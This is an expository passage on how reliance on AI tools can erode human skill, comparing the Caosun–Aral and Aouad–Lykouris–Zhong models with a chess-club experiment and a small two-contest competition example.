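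If AI is a substitute, a skill gap can reinforce itself. Weaker people gain most from the tool, so they use it most and practice least, which makes them weaker and leads them to use it even more. Stronger people gain little from it and keep practicing. The population splits permanently when the tool can take over all the work of the least skilled but adds little for the most skilled. A split is more likely in fields where skill takes a long time to build.

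In Caosun and Aral's example, everyone has a potential skill of 5, and the dividing line is a starting skill of about 1.67. Someone who starts at 1.5 eventually hands all the work to AI, performs at 1.5 with it and has no skill without it. Someone who starts at 2 reaches 5. The gap between them grows from 0.5 to 3.5 with the tool and to 5 without it. The kind of tool that narrows the gap most at first can therefore produce the widest gap later.

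People who care less about the future hand over more work, which raises the dividing line. In another example, a manager who plans three years ahead has a worker hand 26% of the work to AI, while the worker, who plans ten years ahead, would choose 14%. Under the manager's choice, the worker's skill settles at 75% of potential, compared with 86% under the worker's own. A player with a decisive match next month presumably thinks more like the manager.

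Caosun and Aral chose these numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data. They also assume that using AI never builds skill. Support agents who had used an assistant for three months were faster even when the assistant failed, and chess computers made people better players, so the model is a better fit for tools that do the work than for tools that teach.

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows a different way a split can arise. In its model, skill, effort and AI help add up, and people work until the total is good enough. Suppose a total of 10 is good enough. Without AI, someone with a skill of 2 puts in 8 and someone with a skill of 4 puts in 6. Effort builds skill, so the weaker person learns faster and tends to catch up.

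Now a tool becomes available that supplies 5 half the time and nothing the other half. The weaker person can't tell when it has failed, so they trust it and always put in 3. The stronger person can tell, and puts in 1 when it works and 6 when it fails, an average of 3.5. The stronger person now practices more than the weaker one, and the gap starts to grow. Aouad and colleagues show that a population can separate into groups in this way if stronger people are better at spotting AI errors and the tool is good enough when it works. If everyone spots errors equally well, no such groups form.

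If Caosun and Aral are right about substitutes, strong users should mostly leave the tool alone, whereas Aouad and colleagues' explanation implies that they should use it and catch its mistakes. In the chess-club experiment, stronger players resisted the button for the best move no better than beginners, which gives the first prediction little support. The experiment couldn't test whether people notice errors, because the advice came from an engine far stronger than any of the players. Aouad and colleagues also assume that people ignore the long-run downside of using AI, but at least some of the chess players recognized that the button wouldn't help them win later.

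Neither model includes rivals, and nobody seems to have tested how competition affects skill loss. A small example suggests it could matter. Suppose two equally skilled players compete twice, each time for a prize of 100. Each can use a free tool in the first contest but not in the second, and using it reduces their skill. If only one player uses it, that player wins 70% of the time in the first contest and 35% in the second, for an expected total of 105. The other expects 95. If both use it or neither does, each expects 100.

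Using the tool is better by 5 whatever the rival does, so both use it. Each wins half the time in both contests, as they would without the tool. But both play the second contest worse than they could have, and this doesn't show in their results.
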